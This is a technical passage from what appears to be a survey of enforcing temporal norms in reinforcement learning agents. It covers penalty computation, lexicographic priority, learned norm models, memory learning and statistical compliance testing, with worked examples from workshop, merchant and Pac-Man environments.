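Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state and action, the best expected return. Convex hull value iteration stores a set of vectors, with one component for each objective, and keeps every vector that is best for some weights:

H(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · hull of all H(s′, a′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the vector of rewards, and the hull covers all actions a′ available in the next state s′. After the sets converge, the algorithm picks out the policy π* that follows the engineer's ranking. A linear program, which finds the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, then computes the penalties:

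minimise r₁ + … + r_N

subject to V_{π*}(s) ≥ V_π(s) + ε for every state s and every other policy π on the hull, with every rᵢ > 0

V is the expected reward from the main task minus the penalties, and ε is a small positive margin that prevents ties.

Suppose the workshop has two norms. Norm A, which ranks first, requires the agent to return a borrowed tool before leaving. Norm B forbids staying past closing time. Shortly before closing, the agent has these choices:

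| Situation | Choice | Breaks A | Breaks B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has a borrowed tool | Leave at once | yes | no | 10 |
| | Return the tool and leave late | no | yes | 8 |
| The agent has no tool | Leave at once | no | no | 10 |
| | Work past closing time | no | yes | 15 |

The ranking requires the agent to return the tool in the first situation and to leave at once in the second. Without discounting, the constraints are

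8 − r_B ≥ 10 − r_A + ε

10 ≥ 15 − r_B + ε

With ε = 0.1, the smallest penalties are r_B = 5.1 and r_A = 7.2. The agent gains 5 by working late, so r_B has to exceed 5. The penalty for A has to exceed r_B plus the 2 points that the agent loses by returning the tool.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that every policy optimal under the computed penalties follows the ranking. The theorem depends on the monitors counting violations correctly and the agent learning an optimal policy. Convex hull value iteration also needs the transition probabilities, although the restraining bolt itself works without a model. To keep the linear program small, the implementation includes only the constraints for states in which a run can start, so the guarantee covers only runs from those states.

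The combination of a convex hull and a linear program comes from research on moral values. A recent paper in that line, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), applies it to an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour depends on how the engineer ranks safety, comfort and achievement. In earlier versions of that work, an engineer wrote the reward for each value by hand, whereas Neufeld and colleagues derive the rewards from violation specifications.

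### The merchant's two conflicting norms

The 2025 paper tests the method on the merchant, which circles near home when the ban on dangerous squares is the only norm. In this test, the top norm is to reach the market before sunset, and the ban comes second. With the computed penalties, the merchant crosses the first dangerous area, reaches the market in time and avoids the second area, even though the route through it offers more resources.

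The computed penalties are 15.5 for arriving late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous square, even though arriving on time is the more important norm. A merchant that stays near home also loses its income from the market, and this loss probably does more than the penalty to enforce the more important norm. Because the penalties depend on the main task's rewards, an engineer who lowers the price of ore should recompute them.

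Computing these two penalties took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. Neufeld and colleagues call the computation fairly trivial for their other two examples, the pacifist merchant and a merchant with a changing rule about wood. The norms in those examples need no memory, and the pacifist merchant had fewer policies to choose from because it had to keep moving towards the market.

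### Switching a norm off without retraining

Because each norm has its own Q-function, an engineer can switch a norm off after training by leaving it out of the sum:

Q(s, a) + Σ rᵢ f(i, t) Qᵢ(s, a)

The factor f(i, t) is 1 if norm i is in force at step t and 0 otherwise. The engineer may have to solve the linear program again for the remaining norms, but can reuse the hull.

In the test, the merchant is forbidden to extract wood and incurs a penalty of 88.1 if it does. After 15 steps, a permission takes effect that allows the merchant to extract wood when it carries none and cancels the penalty. The merchant passes the first tree without touching it, takes wood from the second once the permission applies, and extracts no more afterwards.

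However, the Q-functions describe what happens if the agent follows its old policy after the next action. Suppose an agent that owes a tool can return it at a side door, for a total reward of 9, or walk to the main exit. There it can detour to return the tool, for a total of 8, or leave with it, for 10 before any penalty. With a penalty of 20 for leaving with the tool, the best policy uses the side door, and would make the detour if it ever reached the main exit. The Q-value of walking to the main exit is therefore 8. If the engineer switches the norm off, the agent compares 9 with 8 and still uses the side door, although it could now earn 10 by leaving through the main exit with the tool.

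Switching a norm off for good in this way never leaves the agent with a worse policy than its old one, judged by the remaining norms and the main task, but the new policy may not be optimal. The stored hull, by contrast, contains an optimal policy for every set of weights, as Barrett and Narayanan point out, so the agent can change its weights and act optimally without relearning. Neither method lets the agent plan for a change in advance. The merchant, for example, can't anticipate that a permission is about to begin and wait beside the first tree until it does.

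The engineer also has to decide whether a monitor keeps running while its norm is off. If it does, an agent that borrows a tool during that time is obliged to return the tool as soon as the norm is switched back on; otherwise, the agent can keep it.

### How the states multiply again

In the worst case, every deterministic policy is optimal for some weights, and the hull contains |A|^|S| policies. With monitors, |S| is the number of enlarged states. An environment with ten states and five actions has 5¹⁰ policies, about 9.8 million. Adding one monitor with two live states doubles the number of states to twenty, which gives 5²⁰ policies, about 95 trillion. Each further monitor of this kind squares the number of policies again. The hull can grow exponentially with the number of enlarged states, which can itself grow exponentially with the number of norms.

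The hull is usually far smaller than this bound. In Barrett and Narayanan's resource-gathering game, on which the merchant game builds, only six policies are optimal for some set of positive weights. But operations on the hull also take more computation as the number of norms grows. With n points on the hull and d objectives, they can multiply the computing time of each update by a factor of the order of n^(2⌊d/2⌋), where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. Ten norms and a main task make eleven objectives, so with only 100 points on the hull the factor can reach 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. Barrett and Narayanan expect the method to be practical with about five objectives or fewer, such as a main task and four norms.

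An engineer can reduce the computation by considering only positive penalties and only the enlarged states that can occur. But an engineer who can compute the hull has little need for the penalties, because the hull already contains the best policy for the ranking, and training the merchant with Q-learning afterwards only finds that policy again.

An agent can also learn a strict ranking directly, without penalties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* presents algorithms that maximise the first reward, then the second among the policies that are best for the first, and so on, and proves that they converge to policies that respect the ranking. Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, extend the theory to environments with linear transitions and rewards. These methods avoid the hull, but the agent's state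 must still include the monitors' states. They also need some tolerance for error, because two actions that are equally good for the top norm will rarely have exactly equal estimates. Without a tolerance, these small errors would decide between the actions before the second norm had any effect.

### The car that never leaves the garage

Strict priority has a more basic problem, which Neufeld and colleagues (2026) illustrate with a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk of a collision, while staying in the garage carries none, so under strict priority the car never leaves the garage. Lower-ranked norms and the passenger's wishes can't change this, because they count only when choosing among policies with the lowest possible collision risk.

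If a trip is worth 10 points and leads to a collision once in a million trips, the car stays parked when the collision penalty exceeds 10 million points and drives when it is lower. The linear program would return a penalty just above 10 million because it enforces the ranking. The merchant that circles near home behaves similarly, obeying the ban on dangerous squares at the expense of everything else.

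This problem did not appear in the 2025 test because the merchant's two norms leave it a clear choice: it can reach the market before sunset if it crosses one dangerous square. In Pac-Man the ghosts move at random, so almost every move slightly changes the risk of breaking some norm. Under a strict ranking, the agent would then give up any amount of compliance with the lower norms for the smallest improvement in the top one.

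One remedy is to set a threshold for each objective. Once the agent meets the first threshold, it optimizes the second objective, so the car could drive as long as its collision risk stayed below a limit. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that this approach also has practical shortcomings, and proposes fixes and a new algorithm. Neufeld and colleagues instead relaxed the ranking itself.

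### Searching for penalties

Convex hull value iteration is infeasible for Pac-Man, so the 2026 study tries out many sets of penalties and scores the policies that result:

1. An optimisation program picks a penalty between 50 and 5,000 for each norm.
2. A learner trains five policies from scratch with these penalties.
3. Each policy plays 1,000 games, and the program computes an average score ζ.
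4. The program uses the scores so far to pick the next set of penalties.

Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 such trials for each norm base. The score is

ζ = E[G / r_max] + Σ b^w(i) × E[(mᵢ − vᵢ) / mᵢ]

G is the game score and r_max is the highest possible score. vᵢ is the number of times norm i is violated in a game, and mᵢ is the highest possible number. The second fraction is therefore 1 for a game without violations and 0 in the worst case. The rank w(i) is higher for more important norms, and two norms can share a rank. The base b, set to 10 in the search, determines how much more each rank counts than the one below it.

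In the HungryVegetarian norm base, the duty to eat a ghost in time has rank 2 and the ban on eating orange ghosts has rank 1. In each game, Pac-Man can miss the deadline at most once and eat the orange ghost at most twice. At b = 10, one more missed deadline in 100 games lowers ζ by 100 × 0.01 = 1, and eating 20 fewer orange ghosts raises it by 10 × 0.2/2 = 1. The search therefore accepts an additional missed deadline if it prevents Pac-Man from eating more than 20 orange ghosts. In general, one missed deadline offsets 2b orange ghosts eaten. At b = 100 that is 200, the most Pac-Man can eat in 100 games.

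As b grows, the score approaches a strict ranking. Sherali and Soyster showed in 1983 that for any solution that follows a strict ranking, there is a value of b above which it has the highest weighted sum. In the 2026 study, b is deliberately set well below that value.

For the vegan norm alone, the search produced a penalty of 1,637. Larger penalties made Pac-Man eat fewer ghosts and score less, until both figures levelled off. For HungryVegan, where the norms conflict, raising a norm's penalty generally reduced violations of that norm, but a very large vegan penalty made Pac-Man miss more deadlines.

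Since ζ is a weighted sum of the game score and the violations, an engineer can also calculate penalties from it directly. Multiplying ζ by r_max gives the game score minus r_max × b^w(i) / mᵢ for each violation, plus a constant. For the vegan norm, the penalty would be 1,795 × 10/4 = 4,487.5. For the hungry norm at rank 2, it would be 179,500, far above the upper limit of the search. With penalties calculated this way, an agent that did not discount rewards and always found the best policy would get the highest possible ζ, so no search would be needed. The search is useful because real agents discount rewards and often fail to find the best policy. It also works with scores from which penalties can't be calculated this way, such as one that rejects any policy with more than a fixed rate of violations.

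The search trains five policies in each of 100 trials. At about five hours per policy, the time taken by the longest training runs, this adds up to about 2,500 core-hours, or more than three months on a single core. The trials can run in parallel, and the number of trials doesn't depend directly on the number of enlarged states. Neufeld and colleagues expect larger sets of norms to need only modestly more trials, but they have not tested this.

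### How much the base b matters

To test the choice of b, Neufeld and colleagues reused the HungryVegetarian trials to find which penalties would have scored best for other values of b. Raising b towards a strict ranking reduced missed deadlines only slightly, but the agent ate considerably more forbidden ghosts. The game score also rose, since eating ghosts earns points. A lower b gave much better compliance with the vegetarian norm and only slightly worse compliance with the hungry norm.

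This supports the objection to strict priority, though only for one norm base in one game. The analysis also reuses trials from a search at b = 10, which concentrated on penalties that score well at that value, so a new search at b = 100 might have found better ones.

The final tests suggest that the search is not very precise. For HungryVegetarian, Neufeld and colleagues also trained policies with an alternative set of penalties. With DQN, missed deadlines fell from 17% of games under the set the search had selected to 8% under the alternative, and forbidden ghosts fell from 0.21 to 0.05 per game. With PPO, each set was slightly better on one norm. Five policies per trial may be too few to rank similar penalties reliably when training results vary this much. An engineer could train more policies for each of the best few candidates before choosing one.

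### Guarantee or scale

An engineer who searches for penalties instead of calculating them loses the proof that they enforce the chosen ranking. There is also no proof that 100 trials will find the best penalties in the range, or that the range contains them. As a check, Neufeld and colleagues also ran the search on the merchant game. The search and the 2025 algorithm, which looks for the smallest penalties, found different values, but the merchant learned the same policy with both.

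In a large environment, however, the proof would be less useful than it seems, because it covers only optimal policies and a neural network may not find one. On HungryVegan, for example, DQN missed far more deadlines than PPO did with the same penalties. A theorem about the penalties could not have prevented this, but a search that scores trained policies can detect such a failure and try other penalties. This works only if the search uses the same learning algorithm as the final agent, and the search for HungryVegan used PPO.

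The calculation is therefore better for a small environment with a known model, few norms and little randomness, especially if someone has to justify the ranking to a court or regulator. Of the two methods, only the search is feasible for anything larger. An engineer who uses the search should choose b by working out the exchange rate between violations, as in the example of missed deadlines and forbidden meals, and asking whether the people who wrote the norms would accept that rate.

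## What to do when the norm or its labels cannot be written down

An exact monitor needs a precise norm and correct labels. Sometimes an engineer knows the norm but has to recognise its labels in camera images or speech. In other cases the engineer has only examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, with no agreed wording for the norm. And sometimes the engineer can't say what the agent should remember, so the agent has to learn that as well.

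### Labels that a detector can miss

The monitor for the norm "once warned, keep your distance until told otherwise" has the states *free* and *bound* and uses the corrected reset. Suppose a detector misses 5% of warnings but recognises the labels *near* and *released* perfectly. The agent is warned at step 1, stays near for 50 steps, and is released at step 50.

If the detector misses the warning, the monitor stays in *free* and reports none of the 50 breaches it would otherwise have reported. Only one of the run's 150 labels is then wrong, which makes them 99.3% accurate, but all 50 verdicts are wrong.

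How long an error lasts depends on which label it affects:

| Detector error | Effect on the monitor | When the effect ends |
|---|---|---|
| Missed warning | *free* while the duty is in force | When the duty ends or someone repeats the warning |
| False release | *free* while the duty is in force | When the duty ends or someone repeats the warning |
| False warning | *bound* without any duty | At the next release that the detector reports |
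| Missed release | *bound* after the duty has ended | At the next release that the detector reports |
| Missed or false *near* | One wrong verdict at most | After one step |

False warnings can do the most damage, because nobody will release the agent from a warning it never received. At a rate of one false warning per 1,000 steps, 63% of 1,000-step runs contain at least one. Errors also accumulate across norms. If ten separate events trigger ten duties and the detector misses each event 5% of the time, all ten monitors are correct with a probability of only 60%.

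If the same detector supplies both the memory and the penalties, the agent is never penalised for breaches the detector misses. It learns a policy that is optimal for the reported labels, and its violation statistics undercount its actual breaches.

If the penalties come from an accurate source, such as a simulator, the agent can take the detector's errors into account. In the original workshop, the agent borrows a tool in half of the runs and the penalty is 20. If the detector misses 5% of borrowings, the monitor is in *clear* at the exit in 52.5% of runs, including the 2.5% in which the agent has an unnoticed tool. The chance that the agent has a tool when the monitor is in *clear* is therefore 1 in 21. The expected penalty for leaving directly is 20/21, or about 0.95, which is less than the 2 points the agent would lose by taking the detour. The agent therefore leaves directly, and breaks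 the norm in 5% of the runs in which it borrowed a tool.

A penalty above 42 would stop this, but the agent would then make the detour every time, as an agent without memory does. Better detection helps more. If a borrowing stays visible for three camera frames and the errors are independent, the miss rate falls from 5% to 0.0125%. But a camera that misses a borrowing in one frame will often miss it in the next for the same reason.

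An engineer can also replace the yes-or-no memory with the probability that a duty is in force. If a warning comes on 1% of steps and the detector misses 5% of warnings, each step without a reported warning adds about 0.05 percentage points to this probability. After 100 such steps, the chance that the agent has missed a warning is about 5%. The probability can take infinitely many values, which no finite monitor can store.

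Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, prove a limit of this kind for reward machines. In their example, a hidden coin shows one of two sides. The agent can peek any number of times before guessing the side, and each peek shows the true side with a fixed probability q between ½ and 1. The guess ends the run and earns a reward of 1 if it is right.

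With q = 0.8, one peek makes the agent 80% sure. After two, three and four peeks with the same result, it is 94.1%, 98.5% and 99.6% sure. A reward machine that reads only the observations must output the expected reward for a guess. That reward changes with each peek, so the machine needs a new state every time, and any finite machine eventually runs out of states. If runs last at most H steps, the machine needs at least H − 1 states. Malegaonkar and colleagues also prove that a suitable finite machine exists whenever only finitely many such beliefs can occur.

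The limit applies to machines that reproduce the expected reward of every policy exactly, and an approximate machine can be much smaller. In the coin example, the agent's confidence depends only on how many more times it has seen one side than the other. A counter that stops at a lead of five in either direction has 11 values, and at that lead the agent is 99.9% sure.

### Learning a norm from labelled runs

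People can often recognise that a run was unacceptable without being able to state the rule. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, train a model on runs marked only "safe" or "unsafe". The model is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a list of numbers h, called the hidden vector, and updates it at every step. It works as follows:

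1. The hidden vector starts at zero.
2. At each step, the network reads the state, the action and the hidden vector. It outputs p_t, the probability that this step is safe given what came before, and computes the next hidden vector.
3. The probability that the whole run is safe is p_0 × p_1 × … × p_T.
4. Training adjusts the network until this product is close to 1 for safe runs and close to 0 for unsafe ones.

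One low value is enough to make the product low, so the model can attribute a violation to a single step. Suppose an agent borrows a tool, walks to the exit and leaves with it. The values 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 give a product of about 0.01, which correctly marks the run as unsafe. But a low value at the borrowing step would fit the label equally well. Low and Kumar also label shorter segments of each run, which helps locate the violation. If the segment up to the exit is labelled safe, the low value must belong to the leaving step. If leaving without a tool is also safe, the network has to use the hidden vector to distinguish leaving with a tool from leaving without one.

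The agent's policy receives the hidden vector along with the state. The agent learns one Q-function for reward and another, Q_ψ, for the sum of future values of log p_t, and favours actions with a high value of

Q_R(s, h, a) + λ Q_ψ(s, h, a)

Here λ acts like a penalty that the algorithm sets automatically. The engineer chooses a target d for the share of safe runs, and λ rises whenever the average of log p_t falls below log(d)/(T + 1). With d = 0.9 and runs of 100 steps, this threshold is about −0.001.

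The test is stricter than the target because it averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which penalizes very low values heavily. Suppose the model assigns a safety probability of 1 to 95% of runs and 0.001 to the other 5%. The average probability is 95%, but the average logarithm corresponds to only 71%, so λ keeps rising.

Low and Kumar ran experiments on nine control tasks. In three of them, a simulated walking or hopping robot had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit. In four others, a ball or car could spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safety zone, and two of these tasks also had a speed limit. For each task, they collected about 400,000 runs from an agent that was learning without constraints and labelled the runs with a script. The trained models classified 97–99% of runs correctly.

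With a target of 90% safe runs, the agents learned to respect the hidden rules and still earned good rewards. Low and Kumar checked compliance against the true rules, not the model's own scores. A version that used the target directly, without the stricter test, missed it in all seven of these tasks. Agents whose policy did not receive the hidden vector did worse in three tasks. They did reasonably well in most others, probably because the current state often gives clues about the past. For example, a robot that is moving fast now was probably moving fast a moment ago.

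These rules would be awkward to encode in a finite monitor. The zone rule, another limit of "at most three times in any n steps", alone requires up to 1,160 memory states. The average speed depends on 49 earlier measurements, each of which can take any value. But the labels came from a script that already contained the rules. At one minute per run, a person would need more than 6,600 hours to label 400,000 runs.

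Low and Kumar's method also assumes that a run is safe only if every segment of it is safe, which is untrue for many norms. If a passenger must buy a ticket before every ride, for example, the run {buy}, {ride} is allowed, but {ride} alone is a breach. The network starts each segment with an empty memory, so it would have to label {ride} both safe and unsafe. The same problem arises whenever an earlier action makes a later one permissible. An engineer can avoid it by using only segments that begin at the start of a run.

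A single label per run fails to capture contrary-to-duty obligations, just as a single joint formula does. The engineer needs a separate label, and preferably a separate model, for each norm.

### Learning norms from behaviour

An agent that can watch others who already follow the norms does not need labelled runs. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, extract rules from such demonstrations. The agent treats an action as obligatory in a state if it is the only one demonstrated there, permitted if it is one of several, and forbidden if it was never demonstrated there. The agent then learns its task using only the permitted actions.

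This greatly reduces what the agent has to learn. In a simulated supermarket, two routes may lead from the entrance to the baskets. The agent only has to learn which route to choose at the entrance, because every later step has one obligatory action. Scheutz and Little report that their agent learned faster than standard methods and committed no violations. The method assumes that actions always have their intended effect, so the agent never ends up in a state that no demonstrator has visited.

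These basic rules apply to single states, so they handle history-dependent norms only if the state includes the necessary memory. In the workshop, demonstrators with a tool make the detour and those without one leave directly. If the state at the exit looks the same in both cases, the agent concludes that it may do either. Leaving directly earns more, so the agent always does that, even when it has a tool. If the state includes *owing*, the agent sees only the detour in that state and correctly treats it as obligatory. But an agent that has never seen anyone borrow both a hammer and a saw may not do so itself, because the method doesn't combine what it has learned about each tool.

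A second algorithm can partly learn history-dependent norms. It finds states that all demonstrators pass through in the same order and records which labels change between them. From shoppers who fetch a basket and later pay, it derives the rule that the agent must at some point have a basket and must pay after that. This rule captures the order of events but not that taking goods creates the duty to pay, so it would also apply to a shopper who takes nothing. The order may also reflect a habit rather than a norm. And because the demonstrators never break a rule, the algorithm cannot learn from them what to do after a violation.

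Scheutz and Little also describe earlier methods that infer temporal-logic norms and their weights from behaviour. Those methods can represent history-dependent norms directly but were feasible only in small environments.

The pipeline in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* learns exceptions to norms, but an engineer must write the norms first. Advisers represent stakeholders such as the user or the police, and a reasoning program weighs their arguments about whether a norm applies. Another algorithm uses data to find the reasons that can suspend a norm or bring it back into force. The arguments use facts about the current state, so the pipeline does not track history by itself. An engineer could add a fact such as *owing*, but would need an explicit monitor to keep it up to date. The thesis also warns that agents may exploit exceptions by creating the conditions for them.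 For example, a merchant that may extract wood only when it carries none could drop its wood to extract more.

### Learning what to remember

If there are no labelled runs or demonstrations, the agent can still learn a memory from its rewards. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, treat each memory update as an additional choice. The engineer fixes the number of memory values. One network, ν, chooses the next value from the previous value, the last action and the new observation. A second network, φ, chooses an action from the memory value. Both learn from the formula

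∇J = E[ Σ R_{t:H} ( ∇log ν(m_t | m_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t) + ∇log φ(a_t | m_t) ) ]

where m_t is the memory value, o_t the observation, and R_{t:H} the total reward from step t to the end of the run. Updates and actions that precede high rewards become more likely.

Kar and colleagues prove that training approaches a point at which small changes to the networks no longer improve the expected reward. The policy at that point may not be the best one. In the workshop, an agent that always makes the detour, regardless of its memory, earns 8. Since the memory doesn't affect its actions, changing how it updates the memory doesn't affect its reward. To earn 9, it has to leave directly at one memory value, which increases its reward only if fewer than one in ten runs with that value involve a tool. Random differences between the networks early in training may lead to a useful memory, but the theorem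 doesn't guarantee it.

Kar and colleagues tested their method on five tasks with hidden information, including mazes with identical-looking places, medical treatment with hidden toxicity, and a machine with hidden wear. Over ten repetitions, their method had a higher median score on every task than two methods that learn a memory by predicting future observations, though its results fluctuated considerably in the mazes. None of the tasks involved norms, and the experiments did not compare the method with an explicit monitor.

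Malegaonkar and colleagues' August 2026 study shows how strongly the reward affects what such networks learn. In one of their games, the agent must follow an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the run, so the agent can learn from its mistakes if it remembers them. The table shows how often three of the networks reached the goal:

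| Reward | LSTM | RetNet | GatedDeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| The same, with a bonus for exploring | 17% | 56% | 63% |
| 1 for the goal, minus 1/128 for each step off the path | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with a bonus for exploring | 17% | 55% | 58% |
| 0.1 for each step of progress along the path | 26% | 75% | 67% |

In the third row, the penalty does not change the best policy, because an agent can avoid every step off the path. But all the networks learned to stay on known safe squares and never reached the goal in 20 million steps. This didn't happen in a second game, where every movement carried a small penalty but there was no comparable safe area. Penalising violations can therefore stop an agent from gathering the experience it needs to train its memory.

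The last row shows the benefit of rewarding the agent directly for using the right information. But no network was best at every task. When the task was to repeat ten symbols in reverse order, the LSTM succeeded 91% of the time and RetNet never did.

Norms also require an agent to change what it remembers, for example when a release cancels a duty or borrowing another tool increases a count. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, built mazes in which the agent sees a direction at the start and later signs can reverse it, restore it or cancel the next sign. For each task, they used the smallest automaton that solves it to calculate how many memory states the task needs. They also proved that an agent whose memory can take M values chooses correctly among K equally likely branches with probability at most M/K.

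Several existing networks had their lowest success rates on tasks that needed four or more states. ALER, which combines an LSTM with separate memory slots that it can overwrite, succeeded at least 99% of the time on all five sets of signs in the simplest maze. The most demanding set needed ten states, far fewer than the 1,024 needed for ten separate return norms.

### What the engineer gives up

An engineer who sees a monitor in the state *owing* knows what the agent has to do, but a hidden vector is much harder to interpret. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the memories of agents that had to remember one object and choose the matching one later. The classifiers scored 0.93 for one type of network and 0.88 for another (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), yet the agents did no better than guessing at the task because they did not use the information in their memories.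 Classifiers scored at least 0.94 even on the memories of untrained networks. The test covered only two training runs per network, but it shows that finding a norm's trigger in a network's memory is weak evidence that the agent will act on it.

A learned safety model is also harder to edit. With explicit monitors, an engineer can remove the return norm for saws by deleting one monitor and its penalty. A learned model may represent every norm in the same network. Low and Kumar point out that new safety data can update their model without changing the environment's state space. But an update can change what the hidden vector means, so a policy that relies on it may need retraining. Using a separate model for each norm would limit the disruption.

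A learned model also doesn't give an exact violation count. If it rates every step of a flawless 1,000-step run as 99.99% likely to be safe, it rates the whole run as only about 90% likely to be safe. An engineer can count the steps that score below a threshold, but that count depends on the threshold and on how the model divides blame among the steps.

An engineer should use learning only for the part that is missing. If the norm is clear but the labels are not, it is better to train detectors for the labels and keep the monitors. If only examples of the norm are available, the engineer can try to learn an automaton from them, then read and correct it. Toro Icarte and colleagues have studied how agents can learn reward machines in environments they only partly observe.

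A simulator often provides exact labels that a robot's cameras cannot. During training, monitors can use these labels to assign penalties while a recurrent network learns to estimate the monitors' states from the images. The monitors give the network the correct state to learn from at every step, and the engineer can measure how often the network mistakes *owing* for *clear*.

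## Checking that the trained agent complies

The guarantees for penalties hold only for optimal policies, and a trained policy may not be optimal. The monitor can also be wrong. It supplies both the penalties and the violation count, so its mistakes do not show up in that count, and an engineer should test the monitor before the policy.

### Testing the monitor without the agent

A monitor is small enough to test by hand. The engineer writes short traces, works out from the norm how many violations each contains, and compares the result with the monitor's count. For the workshop, useful traces include:

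| Trace | What it tests | Correct number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| {borrow}, {return}, {exit} | Ordinary compliance | 0 |
| {borrow, exit} | Trigger and deadline on the same step | 1 |
| {borrow}, {return, exit} | Return on the same step as the deadline | 1 |
| {borrow}, {exit}, {borrow}, {exit} | Repeated violation | 2 |
| {borrow}, {exit}, {exit} | Second exit with the same tool | 1 if the duty lapses at the exit, 2 if it continues |
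| {borrow}, { } | Run ends while the duty is pending | 0 |
| {borrow}, then a new run with {exit} | Memory carried over between runs | 0 |

The second trace often exposes mistakes in hand-coded monitors. If a monitor contains only the rule "*borrow* leads from *clear* to *owing*", it ignores the *exit* label on the same step and misses the violation.

The formula gives a pending duty a count of 0, which may not be what the people who wrote the norm intended. An agent could keep a tool without penalty by waiting until the run times out. The engineer should either count pending duties separately or add an *end* label and make the deadline "exit or end".

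A program can also compare the monitor with the formula on every short trace. If two deterministic automata with m and n states differ on any trace, they differ on one with at most m + n − 2 steps. The workshop monitor without its reset has three states, as does the smallest automaton for the formula, so if they agree on every trace of up to four steps, they agree on all traces. With three labels, each step has 2³ = 8 possible inputs, which gives 8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096 = 4,680 traces to check, plus the empty one. The reset still needs hand-written tests, because the formula determines whether a violation has occurred but not how many.

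### Counting violations against opportunities

The usual measure is the average number of violations of each norm per episode. This number can be low because the agent obeys the norm, or because the norm rarely applies. Suppose two agents each complete 10,000 runs in the workshop:

| | Runs with a borrowed tool | Violations | Violations per run | Violations per borrowed tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
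| Agent A | 5,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Agent B | 20 | 10 | 0.1% | 50% |

Agent B has fewer violations per run, but it keeps half of the tools it borrows. Borrowing is optional, so avoiding it is not a violation. Avoidance becomes a problem if the task requires a tool, or if the agent later works somewhere it cannot avoid the duty to return one. To test whether the agent fulfills that duty, the engineer can start some runs with the agent already holding a tool and the monitor in *owing*.

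The choice of denominator affects the violation rate even when violations are rare. In the Pac-Man study, the PPO policies that had to give up a turn after eating a ghost failed to do so an average of 0.0032 times per game. Neufeld and colleagues report this as 0.08% of all possible times, which matches dividing by the four ghosts that Pac-Man could eat in a game. Dividing by the average of 1.1 ghosts it ate per game gives 0.29%.

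When norms conflict, some violations are unavoidable, so the engineer should also count the avoidable ones. Under HungryVegan, Pac-Man has to eat one ghost to meet the deadline. Neufeld and colleagues counted two kinds of unnecessary violation: eating more than one ghost, and eating a ghost in a game where Pac-Man missed the deadline anyway. With PPO, the first occurred in 5.6% of games and the second in 1.6%. With DQN, the rates were 0.4% and just under 1%.

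DQN looks better on both measures, but about half its games ended before the deadline, and it won only 18% of them overall. The published figures imply that DQN missed the deadline in about five out of six games in which Pac-Man either met or missed it. A useful report therefore gives the number of triggers, the violations per trigger and the agent's success at its task alongside the raw count.

### What a clean test record proves

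Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test episodes without a violation. If the chance of a violation in any one episode is p, the chance of a clean record in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 10,000, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. Showing that violations occur in fewer than one episode in a million would take about three million episodes with no violations.

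The bound applies to the situations the test covers. If the agent borrowed a tool in only 100 of the 10,000 episodes, the bound on its violation rate in those episodes is about 3%. The episodes must also be independent. If the policy, the environment and the starting state involve no randomness, all 10,000 episodes will be identical.

Testing several norms weakens the conclusion about each one. To be 95% confident that the bounds for ten norms all hold, the engineer can require 99.5% confidence in each, which raises each bound from 3/n to about 5.3/n.

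Testing one policy thoroughly also gives little evidence of how often the training method fails. Even if 20 separately trained policies all pass, the upper 95% bound on the share of training runs that fail is still about 14%. An engineer who retrains the agent therefore has to test it again. Choosing the best of many policies also biases the results, because some will have done well by luck. Neufeld and colleagues avoided this bias by training and testing new policies with the penalties their search had selected, instead of reporting the best results from the search.

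### When the agent optimises something else

An agent can maximise its training objective and still commit violations it could have avoided, because the 2025 guarantee by Neufeld and colleagues covers only the discounted count of violations. At γ = 0.9, a penalty 20 steps away has about 12% of its full weight (0.9²⁰).

Suppose an agent with a borrowed tool is passing the rack, cannot come back later, and will reach the exit in 20 steps. Returning the tool loses 3 points now, and leaving with it incurs a penalty of 20 points. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, that penalty is worth 2.4 points at the rack, so the agent keeps the tool. The penalty would have to exceed 24.7 points for the agent to return the tool, or 582 points if the exit were 50 steps away.

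Discounting can also give the agent a reason to postpone a violation it cannot avoid. If the agent has lost the tool, leaving earns 10 but incurs the penalty of 20, for a total of −10. Waiting 20 steps before leaving reduces the loss to about 1.2, so the agent waits until the workshop closes and forces it out. In general, the agent does better by waiting whenever the penalty exceeds everything it can gain by going ahead. A test that ends before closing time would miss the violation.

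Raising γ to 0.99 increases the weight of a penalty 20 steps away to 82% of its full value. Potential-based reward shaping does not solve this problem, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Whatever the training objective, the final test should count violations without discounting them.

### Computing the probability of a violation

Probabilistic model checking replaces sampling with a calculation. Once training is over and the policy π is fixed, the agent has no choices left to make. Each enlarged state leads to the next ones with known probabilities, which makes the process a Markov chain. Let xₖ(s) be the probability that a violation occurs within k steps of state s. It is 1 if s is a violation state. For every other state, x₀(s) = 0 and

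xₖ(s) = Σ Pr(s, π(s), s′) xₖ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′

Repeating this calculation 200 times gives the exact probability of a violation within 200 steps, apart from rounding errors. Unlike a test, the calculation includes every possible run.

Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, applied this approach to a neural network that orders blood platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire after about five days, so the network has to avoid both shortages and waste. The tool works as follows:

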